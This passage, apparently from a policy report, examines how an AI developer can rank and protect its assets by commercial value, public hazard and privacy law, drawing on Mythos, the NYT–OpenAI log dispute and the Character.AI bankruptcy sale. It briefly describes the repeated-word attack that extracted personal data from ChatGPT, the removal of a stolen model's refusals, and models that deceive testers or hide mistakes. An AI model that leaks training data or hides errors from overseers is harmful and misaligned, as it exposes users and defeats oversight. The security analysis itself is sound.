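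People who want to keep the insights secret can reply that a general improvement strengthens dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and that nobody can release only the useful part. It also helps developers with less computing power catch up, including any with weaker safeguards. RAND cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, at least partly because of better algorithms. The example is limited because DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

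One way to compare the two sides is by how much time a leak would save. Algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, which is roughly a threefold cut each year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has also grown about fivefold each year, so effective computing power grows about fifteenfold. An insight that cuts the computing power needed by two-thirds is therefore worth about a year of algorithmic progress. To a developer whose computing power is also growing at the usual rate, it is worth about five months of total progress. Leaking it might bring forward both the benefits and the dangers of that developer's next models by about five months.

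Those months are dangerous if defenders need them, for example to fix software before attackers get a new kind of tool. They matter less if the next models pose no new threat or if another firm is about to publish the same idea. The harm also depends on who receives the leak, since a state-backed laboratory can use a method for training huge models but a small group can't. If such a laboratory gets the method, the leak may reduce national advantage more than public safety.

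A firm could reasonably put most broad insights in the middle of its hazard ranking and review them whenever models approach a new threshold. Insights that make a specific weapon easier to build belong near the top, particularly if they work on free models. Weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a firm that ranks an insight highly should protect any weights that would reveal it.

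### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* explains that the company judged the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic made this choice two months before the US government intervened with an executive order and an export directive, and gave up whatever it would have earned by selling the model to everyone.

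The size of the hazard is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That combination may help attackers more than defenders, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can fix a flaw without one.

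The marginal hazard was also likely to shrink quickly. Rosen and Covino note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities, and estimate that Chinese AI is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If so, restricting Mythos could keep such abilities from most attackers for only a few months. That could still be worth the lost sales if the organisations in Project Glasswing used the time to fix their most serious flaws.

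The decision may also have had commercial benefits, since a warning that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities. But OpenAI later made a similar choice. According to Fortune (2026), it planned to give only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cyber functions at first, even though it saw sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue.

Anthropic did not restrict models of this class for long. On June 9, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Those safeguards made the model less dangerous to sell, but someone who stole the weights could run it without them. It is therefore a mistake for a firm to lower a model's hazard ranking because the model has become safe enough to sell.

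## Ranking user data by privacy law

The privacy ranking covers only data about people. It orders that data by how much a leak could harm them and by the legal duties that apply to it. A chat in which someone describes a miscarriage belongs near the top, though it would come near the bottom of the other two rankings.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Article 9 lists special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A firm may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

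The EU's Court of Justice reads this list broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, which made the name special-category data. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription.

Article 32, on security, requires a firm to match its security to the risk for the people its data describes, considering how likely and how severe the harm would be, what technology is available and what it costs. A home address isn't in any of Article 9's special categories, but if a user has told a chatbot that they are hiding from a violent former partner, a leaked address could get them killed. A firm can therefore treat Article 9's list as a minimum and use Article 32 to rank other data higher. After a breach, the firm has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless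 the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

In the United States, the rules depend more on who holds the data. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors that handle records for them. HIPAA protects a diagnosis that a doctor types into an AI tool the hospital has under contract, but usually not the same diagnosis when the patient types it into a consumer chatbot. Organisations under HIPAA must notify patients within 60 days of discovering a breach of unsecured records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar rule for apps that hold personal health records outside HIPAA, but it is unclear how far that rule applies to general-purpose chatbots. Every state also has a breach notification law. These laws typically apply when someone steals a name together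 with a social security number or bank details, and many also cover medical information.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see, correct and delete what a business holds about them. Its list of sensitive information resembles the one in Article 9 but adds passport numbers, account passwords and precise location. The list also includes the contents of people's messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. A developer could argue that it is the intended recipient of a chat with its own model, though any health details in the chat would still be sensitive. If poor security lets a thief take certain kinds of unencrypted data, each resident affected can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving a loss.

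### Four kinds of data

These rules suggest the following order for a developer with a consumer chatbot.

| Data | What it may reveal | Legal position | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Illness, sex life, beliefs, crimes, other people's secrets | Often special-category data, even if the firm never asked for it | Top |
| Uploaded files | Passports, medical records, payslips, contracts | As for chats, and identity numbers can trigger US breach notices | Top |
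| Account records | Names, email addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Ordinary personal data in Europe, but passwords and card numbers can trigger US notices | Middle, or top if they show who wrote which chat |
| Training data with personal details | Whatever people have posted about themselves or others | Still personal data in Europe, even if it is public | Middle for public web pages, top for users' own chats |

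Most chats are harmless requests for recipes or code. But a firm can't tell which ones are sensitive without reading them or having software do so, and a label such as "discusses self-harm" is itself sensitive. Treating every chat as if it were among the most sensitive is simpler. Uploaded files often describe people who never agreed to share their data, such as the patients in a doctor's spreadsheet.

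Keeping account records apart from chats reduces the damage if a thief gets only one of them, but it doesn't make the chats anonymous. People tell chatbots much more than they type into a search box, and even searches can identify them. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and two reporters soon traced one set to a woman in Georgia.

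Training data taken from the public web may still need to be kept secret. It may contain a page that its author has since taken down, or bring together details about one person that were previously scattered over many sites. The firm would have to check for both before assuming that a leak would add nothing to what is already public.

### Where the privacy ranking departs from the others

Chat logs have some commercial value, because a rival could use them to learn what customers want or to train a model. But losing them would usually hurt the firm much less than losing its best weights, and the harm to users doesn't depend on whether a rival profits. The logs also wouldn't rank high as a public danger, because a leak would be unlikely to reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. A leak of a million chats would instead cause many separate harms, such as blackmail, lost jobs and broken marriages.

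These harms also depend little on the model's age. Weights lose commercial value when a better model appears, but a user's HIV diagnosis is just as sensitive after the model they discussed it with is retired. The user can't change their medical history the way they can change a leaked password. So if a firm moves a retired model's files to cheaper storage with looser access, it should not move the chat logs with them.

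A firm that retires a model may be able to delete its chat logs instead of continuing to secure them. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, so retirement is a good time to check whether anyone still needs the logs. Deletion is often the cheapest way to protect old chats, though deleting the only copy of a model's weights would destroy an asset.

People also have rights over the data that describes them. A firm can decide alone who sees its training recipe, but a European user can demand a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and in many cases its deletion. Trade secrecy can justify withholding part of an answer but not refusing to answer at all. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that a firm that relies on trade secrets in such a dispute must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in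 secrecy against the user's right of access. An impostor could also use an access request to steal someone else's chats, so a firm needs to check identities carefully before it sends anything.

### Deletion and the search for misuse

The logs that put users' privacy at risk also help a developer catch people who misuse its models. Someone trying to make a weapon might spread questions over several months and accounts so that no single chat looks suspicious. If the developer deletes all its logs after a few weeks, it may never see the pattern.

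Under the GDPR, a firm can refuse some deletion requests if it has an overriding reason to keep the data. California law also lets a firm refuse them for security reasons if keeping the data is necessary and proportionate. A firm can more easily defend keeping a suspicious conversation on these grounds than keeping every conversation in case one turns out to matter.

OpenAI's 2025 policy, which its chief operating officer explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), was a compromise of this kind. When a user deleted a chat, OpenAI scheduled it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it had to keep the chat for legal or security reasons. Some business customers had "zero data retention", under which OpenAI never stored their prompts or the model's answers. That protects privacy very well, but the developer has to detect misuse as it happens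 because it can't review the conversations later.

Conversations that a firm keeps because they look suspicious need especially strong protection. The records contain both what the user wrote and the firm's suspicion, which may be wrong. If they leaked, a novelist who was researching a poisoning for a book could look like someone planning one.

### Deletion and the order to preserve

The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and its case depends partly on what ChatGPT has told users. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including those it would normally have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If people who used ChatGPT to get around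 paywalls tended to delete their chats, ordinary deletion would have destroyed evidence.

The order covered chats from ChatGPT's free and most paid versions, and outputs to business customers that didn't have zero data retention. It didn't cover the Enterprise or Edu versions. OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. The company said it stored the data separately, where only a small, audited legal and security team could reach it. The order still increased the amount of data a thief could take.

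The American order also put OpenAI in a difficult position in Europe. The GDPR lets a firm refuse to delete data that it is legally required to keep, but only if the requirement comes from EU or member state law. A firm can also keep data that it needs for legal claims, though it is doubtful that this could justify keeping everyone's chats indefinitely. OpenAI said it had to follow the order while it appealed.

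The general duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts. The European exception presumably reflects the conflict between the two legal systems.

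The next dispute was about which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers wanted 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, then proposed to search those and produce only the ones involving the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). The court thought three safeguards sufficient: the small sample from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the material. It also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the police secretly record.

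The sample left out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, so it didn't include the chats that had prompted the preservation order. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting other logs (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026).

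OpenAI has faced complaints both for keeping chats and for deleting them. A firm can reduce the risk of both by deciding in advance how long it will keep each kind of log and following that schedule until a court orders otherwise. It should also be able to preserve some users' data without preserving everyone's. It shouldn't assume that access controls alone will keep a chat private, since a court can make it hand over any log that still exists.

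### Can weights be personal data?

If a model has memorised facts about people, its weights might be personal data. They would then belong in the privacy ranking as well as the other two. But in July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, because their weights record only statistical relations between fragments of text.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It said that regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

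- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident

To decide whether a model is anonymous, regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from it, whether that is the developer or someone who was never meant to have access. They should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, how it trained the model and how well the model withstood attempts to extract the data. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous.

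Attackers can extract personal data from a trained model. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually printed passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

Filters on a model's answers can block such tricks, but they wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights. A firm that relies on filters should therefore ask whether its weights would still be anonymous if stolen. If they wouldn't, Article 32 applies to the weights, and their theft could be a personal data breach that the firm has to report. A person might also demand that the firm remove their details from the model, which is hard to do reliably without retraining it.

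Later rulings have not settled whether model weights are personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about coded survey comments, that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people. By that reasoning, weights could be personal data for a developer that knows how to extract personal details from them but not for a customer who doesn't.

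In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about memorisation, though both cases concerned copyright. A court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could make the models reproduce them. The High Court in London found that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training images. The cases involved different models as well as different courts, which supports the Board's case-by-case approach.

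Since January 2025, California's privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. The test is what the system can output, so a firm can't avoid it by arguing about how weights store information.

### The sale of Character.AI

Developers can sell user data, though most think of it as something to guard. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. Its owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, while facing lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Smalley reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) that the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it.

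A bankrupt company sells its assets to pay its creditors, so it has good reason to include everything that might raise the price. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data. If a sale would break the company's own privacy policy, the court must have a privacy ombudsman appointed to advise it on whether to allow the sale and on what terms.

Character.AI told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy ambiguous because it suggested that the company could sell at least some chats. A Character.AI chatbot had been much clearer with users who asked whether their conversations were private, promising not to share anything without their permission.

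The genetic testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025, had been more open with its customers. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that 23andMe had warned in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a sale of the company might include personal data. The company had also promised that the statement's terms would bind the buyer.

In November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed.

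The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out the objections that 42 attorneys general made to the sale on November 23. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million belonged to minors. It included sexual conversations with children and adults, and conversations in which users told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. If Character.AI had flagged the user, the chat also came with a risk score, which might have helped protect vulnerable users.

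The attorneys general complained that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. They pointed out that federal law forbids sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and to impose conditions to protect users.

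*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder the next day, after Character.AI revealed that a New York investment firm was backing the bidder. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court also ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman.

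Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data was moving with the platform so that users could keep their characters and chat histories, and that the deal would exclude under-18s' accounts and data. The sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

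The winning bid works out at less than $2 for each US account, and that price also includes the app, the brand and the AI models. A Californian whose medical details leaked through poor security could claim at least 50 times as much, so a firm that protected chats according to their sale price would protect them far too little.

Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the main demands of the attorneys general, but adults' conversations with "therapist" chatbots would still be transferred. The exclusion may also miss children who gave a false age, which they had a reason to do after Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025.

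The models are a further difficulty because, if they were trained on children's chats, leaving their accounts out of the sale won't remove what the models learned. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built its core assets from data it had no right to collect or use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. In 2022 the FTC dealt with a similar problem by making the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission.

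## Combining the rankings: a worked inventory

After a firm has ranked its assets by trade secrecy and by public safety, it has to decide how to protect them, and the two rankings often differ. The example of an imaginary developer with eight assets shows how far they can differ and why it is hard to merge them into one tier per asset.

### Eight assets in three orders

The developer sells consumers a chatbot and sells businesses access to the model behind it. Its flagship is the best model it sells. It still holds the weights of a superseded flagship that it no longer sells. Its testers also use a helpful-only variant, an internal version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model could do without its safeguards. The test transcripts contain the variant's answers about weapons and cyberattacks.

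The ranks in this table are illustrative, and 1 is the highest.

| Asset | Commercial rank | Hazard rank | Difference squared | Privacy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current flagship weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | Depends on what they have memorised |
| Training recipe | 2 | 5 | 9 | Little or no personal data |
| Business plan | 3 | 8 | 25 | Little or no personal data |
| Customer contracts | 4 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
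| Chat logs | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Helpful-only variant | 6 | 1 | 25 | Depends on what it has memorised |
| Superseded flagship weights | 7 | 3 | 16 | Depends on what they have memorised |
| Hazardous test transcripts | 8 | 4 | 16 | Little or no personal data |

The firm is about to launch a new product, so its business plan ranks above its customer contracts for now. The helpful-only variant ranks first for hazard because a thief could misuse it immediately, while a thief with the flagship would first have to train away its refusals. That isn't difficult for someone with the right skills, so the two are closer in hazard than their ranks suggest. The transcripts rank fourth because they may contain dangerous instructions and show where the model's knowledge is most useful to an attacker. Chat logs and contracts could help a blackmailer or a fraudster, but they are unlikely to help anyone kill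 thousands of people.

In the privacy ranking, chat logs come first and contracts second, since contracts usually contain little more than names and work addresses.

### Measuring the disagreement

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A value near 0 means that an asset's place in one ranking is almost no help in predicting its place in the other.

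To calculate it, subtract each asset's hazard rank from its commercial rank and square the result. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out, and it makes large disagreements count for more. Then add up the squares and put the total into this formula, where d is the difference between an asset's two ranks and n is the number of assets:

ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

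With eight assets, the squared rank differences add up to 0 if the two orders are identical and 168 if one reverses the other. Here they add up to 102, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 612/504, or about −0.21. The two orders are slightly opposed, so a firm that protected its assets by commercial rank alone would do a little worse at preventing public harm than if it had ordered them at random. Two assets, the business plan and the helpful-only variant, account for nearly half of the 102.

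The result depends heavily on where the firm puts the helpful-only variant. Ranking it sixth for commercial value assumes that it lacks the later training that makes the flagship good at paid work. If the firm had made it from the finished flagship, a rival would gain almost as much from stealing it as from stealing the flagship. Moving it to second place, and each asset it overtakes down one, cuts the total to 58 and raises ρ to about 0.31, so the two orders would agree weakly.

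The coefficient is therefore more useful for finding disagreements than for summing up a firm's whole inventory. It also doesn't reflect how far apart the assets are. The flagship and the recipe would rank 1 and 2 whether the flagship was worth a hundred times as much or only slightly more.

### Three ways to set one tier

Scores can show how far apart assets are, while ranks show only their order. Suppose the firm scores each asset out of ten for the commercial harm a leak would do, and again for the public harm. The business plan gets 8 for commercial harm and 0 for public harm, and the test transcripts get 1 and 7. The firm then has to combine each asset's two scores into one number that decides its tier.

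| Rule | Business plan | Test transcripts | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 4 | 4 | Both get middling protection |
| 70% commercial, 30% hazard | 5.6 | 2.8 | The transcripts get too little |
| Higher of the two | 8 | 7 | The plan gets controls meant for catastrophes |

Averaging lets a low score for one reason offset a high score for another. The business plan scores 8 for trade secrecy but averages 4 because it is harmless, although a rival would gain just as much from reading it. The transcripts' score drops by nearly as much because nobody would buy them.

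Weighting the scores doesn't solve this. With 70% of the weight on commercial value, the plan gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6 and the transcripts get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.8, so the more dangerous asset gets half the score of the harmless one. A firm could end up with this weighting unintentionally, for instance if seven of the ten people scoring the assets think only about rivals. Reversing the weights gives the plan 2.4 and the transcripts 5.2, which protects the transcripts better but leaves the launch exposed.

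Taking the higher score avoids cancelling, but it assumes that an 8 for commercial value and an 8 for hazard require the same security. If the firm keeps its strictest tier for scores of 7 and above, the plan gets the same protection as assets that could help someone make a weapon. The sales staff who need the plan every day would have to work under rules designed to stop a foreign intelligence service. Some of those rules wouldn't even help, since a cap on outgoing bandwidth can't stop someone from sending out a plan that fits in an email.

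Adding a privacy score makes this worse. If the chat logs score 9 for privacy, the same rule puts them in the strictest tier too. But the staff who look for misuse need to read some of the logs, and the firm has to find a European user's chats when the user requests them.

The US government takes the higher score for most of its own computer systems. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), a standard from the government's technical standards agency, requires agencies to rate each system as low, moderate or high for three aims:

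- confidentiality, or keeping information from people who shouldn't see it
- integrity, or preventing improper changes
- availability, or keeping the system working

The highest of the three ratings, called the high water mark, becomes the rating of the whole system. NIST justifies this by arguing that a failure in one aim usually affects the others. Someone who steals an administrator's password, for example, may be able to read files, change them and shut the system down.

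That argument works less well for commercial value and hazard. A thief who steals the flagship's weights does both kinds of harm, but a leaked business plan won't make any model more dangerous.

The government keeps three separate ratings for each system that handles its most sensitive work, rather than using the high water mark. This practice comes from CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the committee that sets security rules for those systems. The instruction ties each security measure to the aims it serves, so a system that needs high availability but only low confidentiality doesn't start with a long list of secrecy measures that someone has to remove.

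CNSS also treats privacy separately, with its own set of controls. It marks security measures that could harm people's privacy, such as video surveillance, and requires a system's owner to consult a privacy official before using them. An AI developer that watches its staff closely to protect its weights could adopt a similar check. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, proposes changes to help agencies deal better with privacy when they categorise information.

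### A separate label for each reason

A developer can follow the same approach by giving each asset up to three labels, one for each reason to protect it. The business plan would have a high commercial label and no hazard label, the transcripts would have the reverse, and the flagship's weights would have both. Each label has its own handling rules. At the highest level, they might look like this.

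| Question | Commercial label | Hazard label | Privacy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who in the firm may see the asset? | People who need it for their work | Named people, each with a second person's approval | People with a recorded reason, and only the records they need |
| May a regulator see it? | Yes, if bound to keep it confidential | Yes, if the regulator can store it safely or view it at the firm | Yes, where the law allows or requires it |
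| May an outside researcher see it? | Rarely, and under contract | Yes, after vetting and for a stated purpose | Usually only after the firm removes identifying details |
| When does the label expire? | On a set date or at an event such as a launch | When a review finds that a leak would add little danger | When the firm deletes the data |

If an asset has two labels, the firm applies the stricter answer to each question. This is still a maximum, but the firm takes it separately for each question, so a high commercial label on the business plan never triggers the rules for dangerous material. When one label expires, the other stays in force. This matters most for superseded weights, which may lose their commercial label long before they become harmless.

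The labels differ most in which outsiders they exclude. A commercial label keeps an asset from rivals, but it gives the firm little reason to refuse a regulator who has promised confidentiality. A hazard label keeps an asset from people who might misuse it, and a rival's safety team probably wouldn't. A firm with a single "top secret" tier would have to turn away both the regulator and the safety team, or make an exception each time.

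The rules for government secrets suggest further details. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out how American officials classify information, requires whoever first classifies a document to identify themselves and give a brief reason. They must also show which parts are secret and set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they can't choose an earlier date, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25.

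Ten years would be far too long for most of an AI developer's commercial secrets, since a launch plan may be worthless within months. It is harder to know in advance when a hazard label should expire. The order similarly exempts key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from its normal time limits. A firm could set a date to review each hazard label instead of letting it expire automatically.

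Officials in serious doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and if they doubt the level, they must choose the lower one. A developer could copy this rule for commercial labels, because a mistake would harm only the firm. The opposite rule seems safer for hazard labels, because the firm can release an over-protected file later but can't take back a leaked one. The firm could use the higher level while it investigates, and set an early review so that the label doesn't become permanent.

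The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A firm may keep secrets from competitors, but it should give them a commercial label. If staff use the hazard label to keep a valuable but harmless technique from a rival, colleagues will stop believing the label when it appears on something dangerous.

How much security an asset needs depends on how many thieves it attracts as well as on its labels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a firm may therefore protect its weights more strictly than its insights, even if both have the same labels.

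An asset listed under one label may also need several kinds of protection. For example, the measures that protect the training recipe's code won't stop a researcher from describing the recipe to someone.

### What separate labels cost to run

An asset with all three labels, each with three levels, can have any of 27 combinations. Staff need to learn only nine sets of rules, because each label means the same thing whatever else is on the file. Even so, someone has to write those rules, train people to use them, check the results and review labels when they are due to expire.

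The American government's experience suggests that this can take years. In 2010 it set up a programme for "controlled unclassified information", meaning material that isn't classified but still needs protection for reasons such as privacy, business secrets and police investigations. Agencies had been inventing their own labels, which made it harder to share information even with people who had a right to it.

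ISOO, the office that oversees government secrecy, reports on the programme's progress at 82 departments and agencies in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). By late 2024, almost four years after the deadline, half had completed their policy, and 41% had finished securing their computer systems. The pandemic and a plan to rewrite the rules caused some of the delay. A company with one chief executive should move faster than 82 agencies, but it would have to do the same kinds of work.

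Labels can also be used for more than their designers intended. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the defence secretary withhold controlled unclassified information from people who request it under public-access laws. A label created to tell staff how to handle a document would then become a reason to withhold it from the public. Similarly, a firm's rule about who may open a file can become a rule about what the firm will publish. Writing down separate answers for colleagues, regulators and researchers makes that change easier to notice.

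Written rules also help only if people use them. Agencies keep guides on what to classify and why, and ISOO found faults in eight of the nine it examined. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees ISOO's inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. A developer could avoid this by having the software in which staff create files prompt them for a label, a reason and an expiry date. ISOO recommends similar marking tools for classified email.

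### Over-classification

Over-classification means protecting information more strictly than the harm from its release would justify. A firm can over-classify with one label or three, but it will almost automatically do so if it assigns a single tier based on the highest score.

There is plenty of evidence that the American government over-classifies, but no good measure of how much. *Senate Hearing 118-57* cites expert estimates that anywhere from 50% to 90% of classified material could be public without harming national security. It also puts the cost of the classification system at more than $18 billion a year.

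Appeals provide firmer evidence. When an agency refuses to declassify a document, the requester can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. According to ISOO, the panel reviewed 33 documents in the 2024 financial year. It released 20 in full and 6 in part and kept 7 secret, so it overruled the agency at least partly on 79% of them. But people appeal when they think they have a good case, and some of the documents dated from 1961 and 1991, so agencies may have been right to classify them at first. The figures are better evidence that agencies keep documents secret for too long than that they classify too many. The panel decided only 14 appeals that year, and about 1,200 more were waiting.

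ISOO inspected 161 classified documents and found errors in 34% of them, but the most common error was a missing list of sources. A firm that audits its own labels should count clerical mistakes separately from wrong classification levels, or it may spend its time correcting forms while harmless files stay restricted.

Officials have strong reasons to choose secrecy. Goitein (2023) told a Senate committee that officials who fail to protect sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. *Reducing National Security Overclassification* (2014) adds that classifying a document has no downside for officials or their agencies. It also suggests that many people in national security think over-classification is widespread but rare in their own office.

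A company pays for its own security, which should make it more careful about what it restricts. But the employee who labels a file doesn't pay for protecting it, and may lose their job if the file leaks. Restricting the file makes work harder for colleagues who can't open it and may not know it exists.

Most secrecy labels are copied from earlier ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* reports that officials made 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide counts. They made 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for every original, by reusing or summarising information that was already classified. Under the executive order, a document that draws on several secret sources is assigned the longest secrecy period set for any of them. If an AI firm had a similar rule, one line from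 a hazardous transcript could put a whole series of reports in the top tier.

A developer can look for these signs that it is over-classifying:

- The top tier grows every quarter, and almost nothing ever leaves it.
- Many labels have no reason, owner or expiry date.
- Two people who label the same file independently often choose different levels.
- Files keep their labels after the firm has published what is in them.
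- Managers grant so many exceptions that approval has become a formality.

The firm can easily test the third sign with a sample of fifty files. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the rules are too vague, in which case the firm could reword them before blaming its staff.

A right to object to secrecy labels is of limited help. The executive order encourages officials to challenge labels they think are wrong, forbids retaliation and provides for an impartial review. Yet ISOO reports that only one such challenge reached the appeals panel in the 2024 financial year. The panel upheld the secrecy but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret. Other challenges may have ended within the agencies, but an employee gains little from disputing someone else's label.

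The Knight First Amendment Institute recommends financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify and awards for staff who successfully challenge classification decisions. Agencies would also have to put 10% of what they spend on secrecy into declassification. A developer could adopt the awards immediately. The 10% rule would be harder, because the firm would first need to know what its secrecy costs, and the government can't work out its own costs. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO couldn't tell whether the earlier falls reflected real savings or different accounting.

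### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers need some of the most dangerous assets in the inventory. A researcher studying why a model deceives its testers may need the model's weights. One building a filter for harmful answers needs examples of them, and may want to run the helpful-only variant to produce more. Strict rules for these assets are justified, so some delay is unavoidable. Over-classification adds to the delay when the team that grants access to these assets also has to handle every request to see the business plan.

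How much research this prevents is uncertain. The strictest rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for insights would slow AI research in general, including safety research, which depends on sharing ideas as much as other AI research does.

The loss may be greater outside the firm. If one developer finds that a certain kind of training teaches models to hide their mistakes, other developers need to know before they try it. Government secrecy has similarly kept information from people who were supposed to act on it. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a discussion among board members and others about how over-classification slows the sharing of intelligence on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

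Firms can avoid some of this by separating the sensitive parts of their reports. The executive order requires officials to put the secret part of a mostly harmless document in a separate addendum whenever practicable. A safety team could do the same with a report on a model that gave dangerous advice. It would put the exact prompts and answers in an appendix with a hazard label, and use the main text to explain how it ran the test, how often the safeguards failed and what fixed them. The team could then share the main text with other developers without revealing the dangerous advice.

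## Retired models: when commercial value fades before the hazard

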